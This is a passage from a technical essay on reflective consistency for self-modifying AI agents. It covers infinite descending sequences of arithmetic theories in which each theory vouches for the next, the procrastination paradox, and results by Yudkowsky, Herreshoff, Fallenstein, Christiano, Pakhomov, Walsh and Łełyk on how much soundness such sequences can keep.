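A line of agents cannot avoid running out of layers by arranging its theories in a circle, where, for example, T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent and T₁ proves that T₀ is. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) explains why. If T₀ were inconsistent, T₁ could prove that by checking the contradiction, and since T₁ also proves that T₀ is consistent, T₁ would be inconsistent too. T₀ can prove this implication. Since T₀ also proves that T₁ is consistent, it proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. Longer circles fail in the same way.

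The remaining option is a sequence that goes on forever without returning to its start. Pakhomov and Walsh's recipe works for any order that a machine can compare in a suitable way, even one with infinite descending chains. So let U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on be theories where each U_x consists of PA and the soundness schema of U_(x+1). The first agent uses U₀, its successor uses U₁, and there is always a next theory. The successors don't seem to lose a layer either, because all the theories have the same form.

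Exactly one sequence of theories fits this definition, although it looks circular because each theory depends on the next and there is no last theory to start from. Stiennon reports this result, which Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein obtained at the December 2013 workshop, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*. A program can also list the axioms of U_x for any given x. For each formula, it uses quining to print an axiom about what the same program lists for x + 1.

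The sequence is well defined, but every theory in it is inconsistent. The forum post *Naturalistic trust among AIs* illustrates the problem with a parable in which a mathematician says that infinitely many people have proved a theorem. Her proof relies on her advisor's proof, which relies on the advisor's advisor's proof, and so on, and nobody has ever proved the theorem from scratch. This cannot happen with sound theories, because each person can rely only on someone who uses a weaker theory, and the post argues that such a line of advisors must end. The sequence U₀, U₁, U₂, … has no end, and each theory can prove any statement because the next one can.

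The collapse doesn't depend on the full soundness schema. It already happens if each theory proves that the next is consistent and PA can prove that this holds all the way along:

**Lemma.** Suppose a single program lists the axioms of each of the theories U₀, U₁, U₂, and so on, and every theory contains PA. If PA proves "for every x, U_x proves that U_(x+1) is consistent", then every U_x is inconsistent.

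For the proof, let F be the sentence "for every x, U_x is inconsistent". We reason in PA. Suppose that PA proves F, and take any x.

1. U_x contains PA, so U_x also proves F. In particular, it proves that U_(x+1) is inconsistent.
2. By the assumption of the lemma, U_x proves that U_(x+1) is consistent.
3. So U_x proves a contradiction. Since x could be any number, F holds.

This shows that PA ⊢ □_PA F → F, so PA ⊢ F by Löb's theorem. PA proves only true statements about the numbers, so every U_x is inconsistent.

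The lemma applies to the sequence above because each U_x has an axiom that amounts to the consistency of U_(x+1). PA can verify from the program's code that every U_x has such an axiom.

The lemma is one half of a theorem that Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay proved independently, answering a question from Haim Gaifman. The other half shows that there are sequences of sound theories in which each theory proves the next consistent, but PA cannot prove that every theory in the sequence does so. Pakhomov and Walsh prove the negative half differently, starting from a theory of arithmetic much weaker than PA. Let D be the statement that there is a sequence of the kind the lemma describes whose first theory is consistent. If D is true, removing the first theory leaves another such sequence, and the removed theory can prove this. So a consistent theory proves D, which means that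 D is consistent with the weak theory. The weak theory together with D can carry out this whole argument, so the combined theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, the combined theory is inconsistent, and D is false.

The proof by Löb's theorem uses PA only as a theory that all the U_x contain. If every agent in an endless line reasons in some extension of ZF, the same argument shows that ZF cannot prove "each theory in the line proves the next one consistent", unless the theories are inconsistent. The agents' shared axioms may prove this for each of the first million theories, but they cannot prove it for the whole line. Fallenstein notes that because the first theory in the sequence found with Christiano is consistent, PA cannot prove that each theory in that sequence proves the next one consistent.

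A sequence avoids the collapse only if each theory can rely on the next but PA cannot prove the pattern for all x. The 2013 paper does this by adding a condition to each soundness axiom. PA can check the condition for any given number but cannot prove that it holds for every number.

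## An infinite descending sequence that is consistent but unsound

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff attach their condition to the number that marks a theory's place in the sequence. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF". With PA as the base theory, T−n consists of PA and, for each formula φ, the axiom:

ψ(n) → (for every x, if T−(n+1) proves φ(x), then φ(x)).

We call ψ(n) the guard condition. The first agent reasons in T−0, its successor in T−1, the next in T−2, and so on without end.

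The extra axioms of T−5, for example, amount to "if 5 does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then T−6 is sound". PA can verify that 5 codes no such proof, so it proves ψ(5), and T−5 therefore proves the whole soundness schema of T−6. If ZF is consistent, the same argument works for any other n. Line 2 of the parent's proof is now valid, and the parent only has to check one number to approve a successor.

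PA cannot prove "ψ(n) for every n", because that sentence states that ZF is consistent. So PA cannot carry out the argument about T−5 for all the theories at once. If it could, the theories would be inconsistent by the lemma on provably descending sequences.

The agents also keep a good deal of mathematical strength. T−n proves the soundness of T−(n+1), which contains PA, so T−n proves everything that PA+1 proves. The same holds for T−(n+1), and since T−n proves that theory sound, T−n also proves everything that PA+2 proves. Repeating this argument shows that every theory in the sequence proves everything that PA+k proves, for every whole number k. The millionth successor is weaker than its parent, but it can still prove that all Goodstein sequences reach 0.

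### A definition with no starting point

The definition is circular in the same way as the one without guards, and the quining program described earlier can list the axioms if it also prints the guard in front of each. It can list the axioms of T−5 without determining what T−6 proves, because it only has to mention T−6.

Stiennon gives Sawin and Fallenstein's proof that only one sequence fits such a definition. Suppose that two sequences of theories, U₀, U₁, … and V₀, V₁, …, both fit the definition, and that PA proves this. Let E be the sentence "for every n, U_n and V_n prove the same sentences". We reason in PA and suppose that PA proves E.

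1. Every U_n contains PA, so U_n proves E as well.
2. Within U_n, "U_(n+1) proves φ" and "V_(n+1) proves φ" are therefore interchangeable. The axioms of U_n and V_n differ only in which of these phrases they contain, so U_n proves all the axioms of V_n.
3. By the same argument, V_n proves all the axioms of U_n. So E holds.

This shows that PA ⊢ □_PA E → E, so PA ⊢ E by Löb's theorem. For the towers T+n, one would prove uniqueness by induction from the base theory. The descending sequence has no base theory, so the proof uses Löb's theorem instead of induction.

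Uniqueness gives a second, quick proof that the theories in the sequence without guards are inconsistent. Let every U_n be a theory whose only axiom is 0 = 1. Such a theory proves everything. The unguarded definition requires U_n to match PA together with "if U_(n+1) proves φ, then φ" for every φ, which also proves everything. So this sequence satisfies the definition, and since only one sequence can, the unguarded theories are all inconsistent.

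The trick no longer works with the guard in place. If U_(n+1) proves everything, the axioms for U_n reduce to "if ψ(n), then φ" for every φ, which is equivalent to "ψ(n) is false". PA can refute that for any particular n by checking the number. But the uniqueness proof applies only to sequences that PA can verify for all n at once, and PA cannot do this for the silly sequence without a proof that ZF is consistent.

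### Why the theories are consistent

The guard blocks one route to a contradiction, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proved that there are no others, by a fairly long argument that uses a truth predicate. A comment on the forum post *Waterfall Truth Predicates* credits Jacob Hilton with a much shorter proof. Its first step is to work out what the sequence would look like if ZF were inconsistent.

We reason in ZF and suppose that ZF is inconsistent.

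1. Let n be the smallest number that codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. Then ψ(n) is false, and PA can refute it. All the extra axioms of T−n begin with "if ψ(n)", so they add nothing, and T−n proves exactly what PA proves.
2. If n is 0, T−0 is equivalent to PA. Otherwise ψ(n−1) is true, so T−(n−1) has the soundness schema of T−n. It is therefore equivalent to PA+1.
3. In the same way T−(n−2) is equivalent to PA+2, and so on up to T−0, which is equivalent to PA+n.
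4. ZF proves that PA+k is consistent for every k. The natural numbers form a set, so ZF can define truth for sentences about them and show by induction on k that every axiom of PA+k is true. So T−0 is consistent.

ZF therefore proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T−0 is consistent". Turned around, this is "if T−0 is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".

So far, this theorem of ZF only covers a situation that hardly anyone believes in. To show that T−0 is actually consistent, suppose it is not. Then there is a proof of a contradiction in T−0, which ZF could check, so ZF would prove that T−0 is inconsistent. Together with the theorem just proved, this means ZF would prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem ZF would be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T−0 is too. Łełyk and Walsh make explicit that ZF would prove the inconsistency of T−0 because "T−0 is inconsistent" is a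 Σ1 sentence, and ZF proves every true Σ1 sentence.

The consistency of each later theory follows from that of the one before it. If T−1 were inconsistent, T−0 would prove this, because the derivation of a contradiction can be verified step by step. But T−0 also proves that T−1 is consistent, so T−0 would be inconsistent. The same argument applies to T−1 and T−2, and so on down the sequence.

The comment on *Waterfall Truth Predicates*, which works with ZFC, adds that one can also formalize the second half of the argument. ZFC then proves that T−0 is consistent if ZFC is inconsistent, and also if ZFC is consistent, so it proves that T−0 is consistent.

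The guard can refer to a theory other than ZF, as long as that theory can prove every finite tower over the base theory consistent. ZF can do this for towers over PA. If the agents reasoned in ZFC, the guard could refer to ZFC plus a strongly inaccessible cardinal. Łełyk and Walsh use a slightly different condition, that no number up to n codes a contradiction. If ZF were inconsistent, every theory from the first contradiction onward would then be just the base theory, with no soundness axioms. With the original guard, T−n would be equivalent to PA, but some later theories would have soundness axioms again. This difference doesn't affect T−0, because T−n would no longer depend on any later theory.

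In a remark on the sequence he developed with Christiano, Fallenstein points out that the guard can even refer to the first theory in the sequence. Here, ψ(n) would then say "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in T−0". If there were such a proof, with smallest code n, T−0 would be equivalent to PA+n. But PA+n is consistent, so there is no such proof. This version does not use ZF and relies only on the consistency of the finite towers.

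### Why they are unsound

Fallenstein describes the 2013 theories as consistent but "unsound". Every T−n proves that ZF is inconsistent.

To see this, let A be the sentence "for every n, ψ(n)", which expresses the consistency of ZF, and let W_n be T−n with A added as an axiom.

1. W_n proves ψ(n) directly from A, without checking anything. With the axioms of T−n, it then proves the soundness schema of T−(n+1).
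2. W_n can now argue as follows. Suppose W_(n+1) were inconsistent. Then T−(n+1) would prove that A is false. Since T−(n+1) is sound, A would be false. But A is an axiom. So W_(n+1) is consistent.
3. The argument is the same for every n, so PA proves "for every n, W_n proves that W_(n+1) is consistent".
4. By the lemma on provably descending sequences, every W_n is inconsistent.
5. Adding A to T−n therefore produces a contradiction, which means that T−n proves that A is false.

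If ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians think, T−n has proved a falsehood. It proves that ψ(n) fails for some n, although it also proves ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on for every specific number. The theory "PA plus PA is inconsistent" behaves the same way, but it has the false sentence as an axiom, while T−n derives it from axioms that look like plain statements of trust.

Every model of T−0 is nonstandard and contains an element K, larger than every ordinary number, that "codes a contradiction in ZF". If K is the smallest such element, the short consistency proof applies inside the model, and T−0 looks like PA with K layers of soundness axioms. T−1 then looks like PA with K − 1 layers, and T−2 like PA with K − 2. Each approval uses up a layer, as it did with T+7, but repeatedly subtracting 1 from K never gives an ordinary number.

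A cleverer guard would not help, because the proof of unsoundness does not depend on what ψ means. For any checkable condition, every theory in the sequence proves that the condition fails for some number. If it does fail somewhere, the line of trust breaks there, and if it never fails, the theories are unsound. With the guard that refers to T−0, every theory in the sequence, including T−0 itself, proves that T−0 is inconsistent.

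*Waterfall Truth Predicates* has the same problem, with truth in place of proof. The post proposes an infinite sequence of truth predicates, True₀, True₁, True₂, …, each of which applies only to sentences that contain later predicates. A guard like ψ(n) governs the axioms for each predicate. The problem comes from Yablo's paradox, an endless list of sentences S₀, S₁, S₂, … in which each sentence denies the truth of all the later ones. Suppose S₀ holds. Then neither S₁ nor any later sentence is true. But if no sentence after S₁ is true, then S₁ is true, which is a contradiction. The theory can therefore refute S₀, and it can refute every other sentence on the list in the same way. Yet if all the sentences are false, each one correctly denies the truth of the later ones. The theory avoids a contradiction only if it cannot prove the general statement that every sentence on the list is false,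 even though it can refute each one separately. The post concludes that the system is unlikely to be very useful even if it is consistent.

### What the agent gets wrong

Suppose a computer checks the numbers 0, 1, 2, … in turn and rings a bell when it finds one that encodes a contradiction in ZF. An agent that reasons in T−0 can prove that the bell will ring. If the agent's goal were to make the bell ring, it could prove that switching on the computer achieves the goal, and it would then have no reason to do anything else.

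An agent that uses T−0 also falsely believes that the guard fails for some k. If it did, T−k would be no stronger than PA, and the agent that uses T−k could not rely on its successor in the usual way. The first agent therefore expects the line of trust to break at some point, although every agent in the line will be able to approve the next. In the parable about the thesis advisors, *Naturalistic trust among AIs* suggests that something must decrease along a trustworthy chain until it reaches zero, at a person who actually proved the theorem. The agent that uses T−0 wrongly believes that its own chain is like this.

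Yudkowsky and Herreshoff defend the belief as harmless in practice, and a good argument supports them. The agent can never prove that the bell will ring within the next hour, or within the next billion years. If T−0 proved such a claim, PA could refute it by a finite calculation, and T−0 would be inconsistent. So the agent cannot be wrong about anything with a deadline, as long as a computer could in principle calculate what happens before then. It will never expect the contradiction at any particular number, or expect any particular successor to be the last. The registers from the earlier example are safe for the same reason.

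They still did not want to build an agent on this sequence, because the designers would be giving the agent a belief they themselves consider false. That belief can affect what the agent does today. If it only concerned bells that ring in the infinitely distant future, the objection might seem fussy.

Fallenstein and Soares describe the problem as the procrastination paradox, after people who are forever planning to do a piece of work later. Suppose the goal is that somebody presses a button at some time, no matter when. Each agent can press it now or wait, and if it waits, its successor faces the same choice. An agent presses the button unless it has a proof that waiting will also lead to a press. They present the paradox for an agent that trusts a later version of itself with the very same theory, but the reasoning carries over to T−n. The first agent, which reasons in T−0, can argue as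 follows:

1. If I wait, my successor will either press the button or wait.
2. If it waits, it has found a proof in T−1 that the button will get pressed anyway.
3. T−1 is sound, so in that case the button will get pressed.
4. Either way the button will get pressed, so I may wait.

The first agent waits. Its successor can make the same argument about T−2, so it waits too, and if every agent finds this argument, nobody ever presses the button. Each agent has proved a false Σ1 sentence, "somebody presses the button at some time". The sentence would be true if the line of agents ended, as they believe it does, because the last agent would have nobody to pass the task to and would have to press the button itself.

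*Naturalistic trust among AIs* argues that a solution has to work in infinite worlds, even though we probably live in a finite one, because ordinary mathematics can describe infinite worlds. This is its reply to an objection it anticipates from Yudkowsky, that real agents don't have infinitely many successors and that infinitely large worlds cause all sorts of other problems anyway. If a solution failed in infinite worlds, one could turn the story of the advisors into a formal proof of a contradiction.

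An observer can see the harm in finite time, because the button is still unpressed after a day, a year or a century, even though the agents could have pressed it at any time. A finite world would help only if the agents knew a deadline for pressing the button and their goal included it. The last agent before the deadline could then find no proof in favor of waiting. So the belief is harmless for goals with a deadline, and also for goals such as never destroying the world, because a consistent theory that contains PA proves no false Π1 sentence. For an open-ended goal, the belief can keep the agent from achieving anything it wanted, which seems to me enough reason to reject the sequence as a general foundation.

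### Visser's sequence and the charge of nonstandardness

*A descending hierarchy of reflection principles* (Visser, 1988) had studied such a sequence 25 years earlier. It describes an endless list of theories in which each asserts the soundness schema of the next ("reflection principle" is the logicians' name for a soundness axiom). Solomon Feferman and others had studied ascending towers like T+1, T+2 and so on, which grow as someone keeps reflecting on what they already accept, to find out what a person who accepts some mathematics is implicitly committed to. Descending hierarchies, Visser wrote, "rest on presumption", because each theory asserts the reliability of one whose own assertions rest on yet another. He called the theories "thoroughly ungrounded" and offered his paper as a case study of ungrounded statements about provability.

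According to Łełyk and Walsh, Visser's theories are consistent extensions of PA that a computer can list. Like the 2013 theories, they are not 1-consistent, meaning they prove false Σ1 sentences. Visser obtained the sequence from the recursion theorem, a result about programs that refer to their own code. Łełyk and Walsh rebuild it using Gödel's diagonal method, a base theory weaker than PA, and the guard about ZF. Their consistency proof is essentially the short one above.

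Weaver made a related complaint that the 2013 paper's constructions, though clever, had "a nonstandard flavor". This is literally true of T−n, since its theories have only nonstandard models. He thought the flavor was probably unavoidable unless the problem was changed in some fundamental way, and he admitted that his own alternative had it too. Fallenstein and Christiano's sequence, from the same month as Weaver's paper, consists of theories that are true of the ordinary numbers, but each proves only that the next is consistent.

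## How much soundness an infinite descending sequence can keep

Christiano and Fallenstein kept the guard condition of the 2013 sequence but attached it to a weaker statement. Their theory C_n consists of PA and one extra axiom:

ψ(n) → (C_(n+1) is consistent).

Here the guard ψ(n) refers to ZFC instead of ZF. PA can again check it for any given n, so C_n proves that C_(n+1) is consistent. The sequence avoids the procrastination paradox. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists the note on this sequence beside Yudkowsky's write-up of the paradox.

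The consistency proof for T−n also works for C_n, so every C_n is consistent if ZFC is. Fallenstein points out that every C_n is therefore also sound. C_n adds only one axiom to PA, that C_(n+1) is consistent if ψ(n) holds, and this axiom is true because C_(n+1) is consistent. This reasoning fails for T−n because its extra axioms state that the next theory is sound, and a theory can be consistent without being sound.

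The proof that every T−n refutes its own guard also fails here. It relied on the step "if the next theory proves that ZF is inconsistent, then ZF is inconsistent". The statement that ZF is inconsistent is a Σ1 sentence, and C_n cannot prove that the next theory's Σ1 theorems are true.

### Goals of the form "this never happens"

C_n proves that every Π1 theorem of C_(n+1) is true, because it proves both that C_(n+1) is consistent and that a consistent theory containing PA proves no false Π1 sentence.

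Line 2 of the parent's proof is therefore valid whenever "if b takes place, then ∅ or G" is a Π1 sentence. Let G be Fallenstein's goal that the world still exists at every time t, which is Π1 if a computer could calculate what happens up to any given time. We also assume that the world survives if no agent acts, so we can leave out ∅.

Suppose the parent reasons in C_0 and wants to build a successor that will run a country's power stations. The successor will perform an action b only after finding a proof in C_1 that b leads to G. The parent can argue as follows in C_0:

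1. Suppose the successor performs b and the world nevertheless ends at some time t.
2. A long enough calculation shows that b took place and that the world ended. PA can turn this calculation into a proof, so C_1 proves both facts.
3. From its code, the successor performed b only because C_1 proves that the world never ends if b takes place. So C_1 is inconsistent.
4. But 0 does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, so C_1 is consistent.
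5. Therefore the world never ends if the successor acts. It also never ends if the successor does nothing.

The parent may now build the successor. The guarantee has no time limit, even though line 2 uses only a finite calculation. The successor can later use C_1 to make the same argument about an agent that uses C_2, after checking the number 1 instead of 0.

Fallenstein assumes that a bounded calculation can determine whether b happens. The argument also works if "b happens" is a Σ1 sentence, such as "the successor starts the reactor at some time". The statement "if the successor starts the reactor at some time, the world exists at every time" is equivalent to "for all s and t, if the successor starts the reactor at time s, the world exists at time t", which is Π1.

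### Goals of the form "this eventually happens"

Suppose the goal is instead that somebody eventually presses a button. If the successor wrongly concludes that somebody will, no finite calculation can refute that conclusion. The parent therefore cannot derive a contradiction in C_1 from the mistake, so knowing that C_1 is consistent does not rule the mistake out.

A cleverer argument would not help either. Suppose the successor's job is to choose a program and start it, and the goal is for the program to finish. To trust the successor's proofs, the parent needs to prove in C_0 that, for every program p, if C_1 proves that p finishes, then p finishes. This amounts to proving that every Σ1 sentence provable in C_1 is true, because a program can search for a number that makes a given Σ1 sentence true.

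C_0 cannot prove this even about PA, which is weaker than C_1. C_0 is PA plus an axiom A, which is a Π1 sentence. Suppose C_0 proved that all of PA's Σ1 theorems are true. C_0 would then prove its own consistency, as follows. If C_0 were inconsistent, PA would prove the negation of A. That negation is a Σ1 sentence, so it would be true, which contradicts the axiom A. So C_0 would prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent. Łełyk and Walsh use a general form of this fact in their proofs.

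Agents that use the C_n at least avoid the procrastination paradox of Fallenstein and Soares. If every agent waited, the first would have proved in C_0 that some agent presses the button, which would be false. C_0 is sound, so this cannot happen, and some agent does press the button. The drawback is that an agent cannot delegate the task by relying on its successor's proofs.

### How strong the later theories are

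C_n proves everything that C_(n+1) proves, because the extra axiom of C_(n+1) is a Π1 sentence and C_n proves that all Π1 theorems of C_(n+1) are true. C_n also proves that C_(n+1) is consistent, which C_(n+1) cannot prove, so each successor still loses some theorems. Fallenstein argues that the loss eventually stops if one measures strength by proof-theoretic ordinals.

*Reflection Principles and Ordinal Analysis* (Walsh, 2020) informally describes a theory's proof-theoretic ordinal as the least ordinal along which induction suffices to prove the theory consistent. Gentzen's work shows that this ordinal is ε₀ for PA. A stronger theory has an ordinal at least as large, so the ordinals of C_0, C_1, C_2, … never increase. They also cannot decrease infinitely often, so they are all the same from some n₀ onward. If the designers start with C_(n₀), every later agent's theory will have the same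 ordinal.

The argument does not determine how large n₀ is. Fallenstein conjectured that all the ordinals equal ε₀ but had not had time to check. The answer depends on how one makes the informal definition precise, which Walsh calls "no easy task". For instance, Kreisel, Shoenfield and Wang showed that for any reasonable theory, one can build the theory's consistency into a contrived description of some ordinal, so that induction along it proves the theory consistent.

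Pakhomov and Walsh use a definition that avoids this trick. They consider the computable orderings that a theory can prove to have no infinite descending sequence, and take the smallest ordinal at least as long as all of them. Under this definition the conjecture is correct, and n₀ is 0. Georg Kreisel proved that adding true sentences of arithmetic to a theory like PA does not change this ordinal. Each C_n is PA with one true sentence added, so they all have the same ordinal.

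The unchanged ordinal is less reassuring than it sounds, because consistency statements don't affect it, and those are what each agent gives up. The firmer guarantee is that every C_n contains PA.

The C_n also prove less ordinary mathematics than the 2013 theories. Every T−n proves that all Goodstein sequences reach 0, but no C_n can, because in PA this statement is equivalent to the truth of PA's own Σ1 theorems. The designers could fix this by using ZFC instead of PA as the base theory, with a guard that refers to something stronger. But the argument about A also applies to ZFC, so an agent still could not trust its successor to choose a program that finishes.

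### Between consistency and full soundness

Logicians already knew that a sequence like the C_n exists, because the positive half of the theorem by Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay gives a computable one. Such sequences have mostly interested logicians as exceptions. The theories that mathematicians use in practice line up by strength without infinite descent, and Walsh notes that all known exceptions depend on self-reference and similar tricks. A designer of tiling agents wants such an exception, preferably one in which each theory proves more about the next than its consistency.

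To say how much more, we need sentences with alternating quantifiers. A Π2 sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that P(x, y)", where P is checkable. A Σ2 sentence has the form "there is an x such that for every y, P(x, y)". A Π3 sentence begins "for every x there is a y such that for every z", and so on.

A theory is n-consistent if it is consistent with every true Πn sentence. Łełyk and Walsh list two equivalent conditions: all the Σn sentences it proves are true, and all the Π(n+1) sentences it proves are true. The equivalence is easy to verify:

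- If a theory proves a false Σn sentence, the negation is a true Πn sentence that contradicts the theory. Conversely, a theory that contradicts a true Πn sentence proves its negation, a false Σn sentence.
- If a theory proves "for every x, S(x)", where each S(x) is a Σn sentence, it also proves S(0), S(1), S(2) and so on. If these are all true, the general statement is true. So a theory whose Σn theorems are true also has only true Π(n+1) theorems. The converse holds because every Σn sentence counts as a Π(n+1) sentence with an unused quantifier.

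For n = 0, this is the fact that a consistent theory proves no false Π1 sentence. The equivalence indicates which goals a parent could entrust to its successor at each level, although the logic papers do not discuss agents. The last column shows whether a program can list an infinite sequence of sound theories that keeps this level of trust.

| What each theory proves about the next | Additional goals | Example | Possible? |
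|---|---|---|---|
| It is consistent | Π1 | The world never ends | Yes |
| It is 1-consistent | Σ1 and Π2 | Every letter eventually receives a reply | Yes |
| It is 2-consistent | Σ2 and Π3 | From some day on, the machine never breaks down | No |
| It satisfies the full soundness schema | All goals stated in arithmetic | | No |

Pakhomov and Walsh constructed a computable sequence of 1-consistent theories in which each theory proves that the next is 1-consistent. The theories are unsound because each contains the false statement that a certain fragment of PA proves a false Σ1 sentence by some proof with code p. The nth theory also contains the statement that one can stack p − n layers of soundness axioms for Π2 sentences on a weak base theory. No such proof exists, so p is nonstandard in any model of the theory, and one can subtract 1 from it forever without reaching 0.

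A construction by Łełyk and Walsh also yields sound theories if one starts from PA. Its guard is roughly "every Σ1 sentence that has a proof in S with a code up to n is true", where S is a suitable stronger theory. If the guard holds, the nth theory has the axiom that the next theory is 1-consistent. PA can prove the guard for any given n by finding witnesses for the Σ1 sentences. The statement that the guard fails for some n is now a Σ2 sentence, and each theory proves only that the next one's Σ1 and Π2 theorems are true, so the argument by which the 2013 theories refute their guard does not apply.

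A parent with such a theory could apparently leave the button to its successor, since each agent can now prove that if its successor waits, somebody will still press the button. The procrastination paradox does not return, however, if a formula fixes how long each agent may search for a proof that waiting leads to a press, and an agent that finds none in time presses the button. If every agent found a proof in time, nobody would press the button, and the first agent would have proved a false Σ1 sentence. A 1-consistent theory cannot prove one, so some agent runs out of time and presses the button.

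The proofs take longer and longer to find because the numbers needed to confirm the guard grow faster than any function that PA can prove is defined for every input. Approving a successor for this kind of goal is therefore possible in principle at every step, but it soon takes too much computation to be feasible. The C_n do not have this problem, since checking ψ(n) only requires reading n as a proof.

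### Why 2-consistency is too much

Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no program can list an infinite sequence of 2-consistent theories, all containing a weak theory of arithmetic, in which each theory proves that the next is 2-consistent. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) states the theorem using soundness for Σ2 sentences, an equivalent property.

Let B be the weak theory, and let D be the statement that such a sequence exists. We reason in B together with D.

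1. Let T₀, T₁, T₂, … be such a sequence. The statement "from T₁ onward, each theory proves the next one 2-consistent" is true. It has the form "for every x there is a proof", so it is a Π2 sentence.
2. T₀ is 2-consistent, so it is consistent with this true Π2 sentence.
3. T₀ also proves that T₁ is 2-consistent. So T₀ together with the Π2 sentence proves that T₁, T₂, T₃, … is a sequence of the required kind, which means that it proves D.
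4. T₀ contains B, so B together with D is consistent.

B together with D has proved its own consistency, so D is false, as in their proof about merely consistent theories.

Step 2 explains why the limit is 2-consistency. A 1-consistent theory has to be consistent only with the true Π1 sentences, so it may contradict the fact that the later theories vouch for one another. This theorem needs only that the pattern be true, whereas the lemma on provably descending sequences needs the base theory to prove it.

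It follows that no program can list an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each proves the full soundness schema of the next. Arithmetic can define truth for Σ2 sentences, so one instance of the schema is "if the next theory proves a Σ2 sentence, that sentence is true", which implies that the next theory is 2-consistent. Any program that lists an infinite sequence of theories with this kind of trust will therefore list unsound ones, so the 2013 construction could not have avoided them.

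### Sequences that no program can list

Antonio Montalbán and Shavrukov each asked whether the theorem still holds for more complicated sequences, such as those a computer could produce if an oracle told it which programs halt. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how a formula describes the sequence.

One way is for the formula to specify the axioms of the nth theory. A Π1 formula can then describe a sequence of 2-consistent theories, each of which proves that the next is 2-consistent. The oracle can decide whether any Π1 sentence is true, so it makes a difference on this reading.

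The formula can instead assign to each n a program that lists the nth theory's axioms. If each theory must prove that any program the formula assigns to the next place lists the axioms of a 2-consistent theory, a Π2 formula can describe a suitable sequence, but no Σ2 formula can. A computer with a halting oracle cannot produce such a sequence, because a Σ2 formula can describe anything it produces. Łełyk and Walsh also consider a stricter requirement, that each theory prove the 2-consistency of the theory listed by the actual next program. Again no Σ2 formula works, provided each theory can prove that the formula assigns some program to the next place.

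These differences disappear when an ordinary program can list the sequence, because every theory in it can prove what the program outputs next. If the sequence is defined by a more complicated formula, a theory may be unable to prove which axioms the formula assigns to the next theory.

This limits what the positive answer for lists of axioms could do for an agent. The guards in Łełyk and Walsh's construction all hold, so their nth theory proves the same theorems as PA with the axiom "the next theory, as the formula describes it, is 2-consistent". An ordinary program can list these axioms for every n. This doesn't contradict Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem, because the nth theory cannot always prove that the program and the formula describe the same next theory. A parent that inspects its successor's code finds a program, so it needs to trust the theory whose axioms that program lists.

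The agents' programs may also settle which theorem applies. If each agent's program determines its successor's, an ordinary computer can list the whole sequence of agents, no matter how complicated the agents' formulas are.

At a still higher level of trust, there are no infinite descending sequences at all, not even ones that no formula describes. Pakhomov and Walsh consider theories about numbers and sets of numbers, and sentences of the form "for every set X of numbers, …", where the rest quantifies only over numbers. An example is the statement that a given ordering has no infinite descending sequence. They start from ACA₀, which proves the same sentences about numbers alone as PA does. No infinite sequence of extensions of ACA₀, computable or not, consists of theories that each prove only true sentences of this form and also prove that the next theory proves only true ones. One can therefore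 assign each such theory an ordinal that goes down whenever one theory proves this about another. A line of agents with this much trust in their successors has to end, as it does with the theories T+α.

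## Keeping one theory and changing the rule for acting

In every construction so far, the parent and successor reason in different theories. They can instead share one theory T if we change what an agent must prove before it acts. We can then write □φ for □_T φ, and we write Safe(b) for do(b) → (∅ ∨ G), the sentence that an agent must prove under the widened criterion of 2013.

### Two criteria that fail

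People who trust T would accept an action if T proves it safe, and just as readily if T only proves that T proves it safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff tried two criteria based on this idea.

One of them refers to itself. Gödel's diagonal method yields, for each action b, a sentence Q(b) such that

T ⊢ Q(b) ↔ (Safe(b) ∨ □Q(b)).

The agent may perform b once it has proved Q(b), which is defined as "b is safe or T proves Q(b)". This rule permits every action. For any b, the definition gives T ⊢ □Q(b) → Q(b), so T ⊢ Q(b) by Löb's theorem. The rule looks reasonable because one would expect repeatedly expanding the definition to end with a proof that b is safe. T hasn't proved a falsehood, since Q(b) is true simply because T proves it, but the proof doesn't show that b is safe.

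The other criterion allows any number of layers of proof. Let □^k Safe(b) mean "T proves that T proves that … b is safe", with k layers, and let P(b) mean "Safe(b), or □^k Safe(b) for some k". The agent may perform b once it has proved P(b). If T is sound, this criterion approves only safe actions, because P(b) is then true and, since whatever T proves is true, we can remove the layers one at a time until Safe(b) is left.

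A problem arises when the agent wants to build a copy of itself. The parent can tell from the copy's code that the copy performs b only if □P(b), but it needs to conclude P(b). If it knew that the copy had proved □□□Safe(b), it would have four layers, and P(b) would follow. But it knows only that the copy has proved that some number of layers exists, and T cannot prove from this that one does. That step requires T ⊢ □P(b) → P(b), which by Löb's theorem holds only if T already proves P(b). If the criterion reproduced itself for every action, it would therefore approve every action, as Q(b) does.

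One could also give the agent a separate permission for each number of layers, so that a proof of Safe(b), □Safe(b) or □□Safe(b) would be enough. Weaver points out that the agent might then prove "Safe(b) or □Safe(b)" without being able to prove either half. The action is safe in both cases, but none of the permissions applies. Deleting every □ from a proved sentence and acting on what remains would be worse. PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1", which is Gödel's second theorem. Without the references to proof, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1".

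### A laxer rule for internal changes

The parent's original proof breaks down at the step from "the successor has proved b safe" to "b is safe". An agent can skip this step if it follows two rules:

- It performs an external act b only after proving Safe(b) in T.
- It makes an internal change only after proving in T that the changed agent will still follow both rules.

For example, to install a faster proof search, the agent has to show that the motors will still move only after a proof in T, but it doesn't have to show that the movements will be good. Its designers, who believe that T is sound, can see that every external act will be safe no matter how often the agent rewrites itself.

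This gives up the naturalistic principle, so what the agent can do depends on the boundary between agent and world. Under the second rule, a robot could copy its code onto a spare chip in its own chest. Building a second robot around the same chip would be an external act, so the first rule would apply and the Löbian obstacle would return. The second rule also prevents the agent from moving to a theory stronger than T, even one its designers trust just as much, because a proof in the stronger theory need not correspond to any proof in T.

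### Safe for κ more steps

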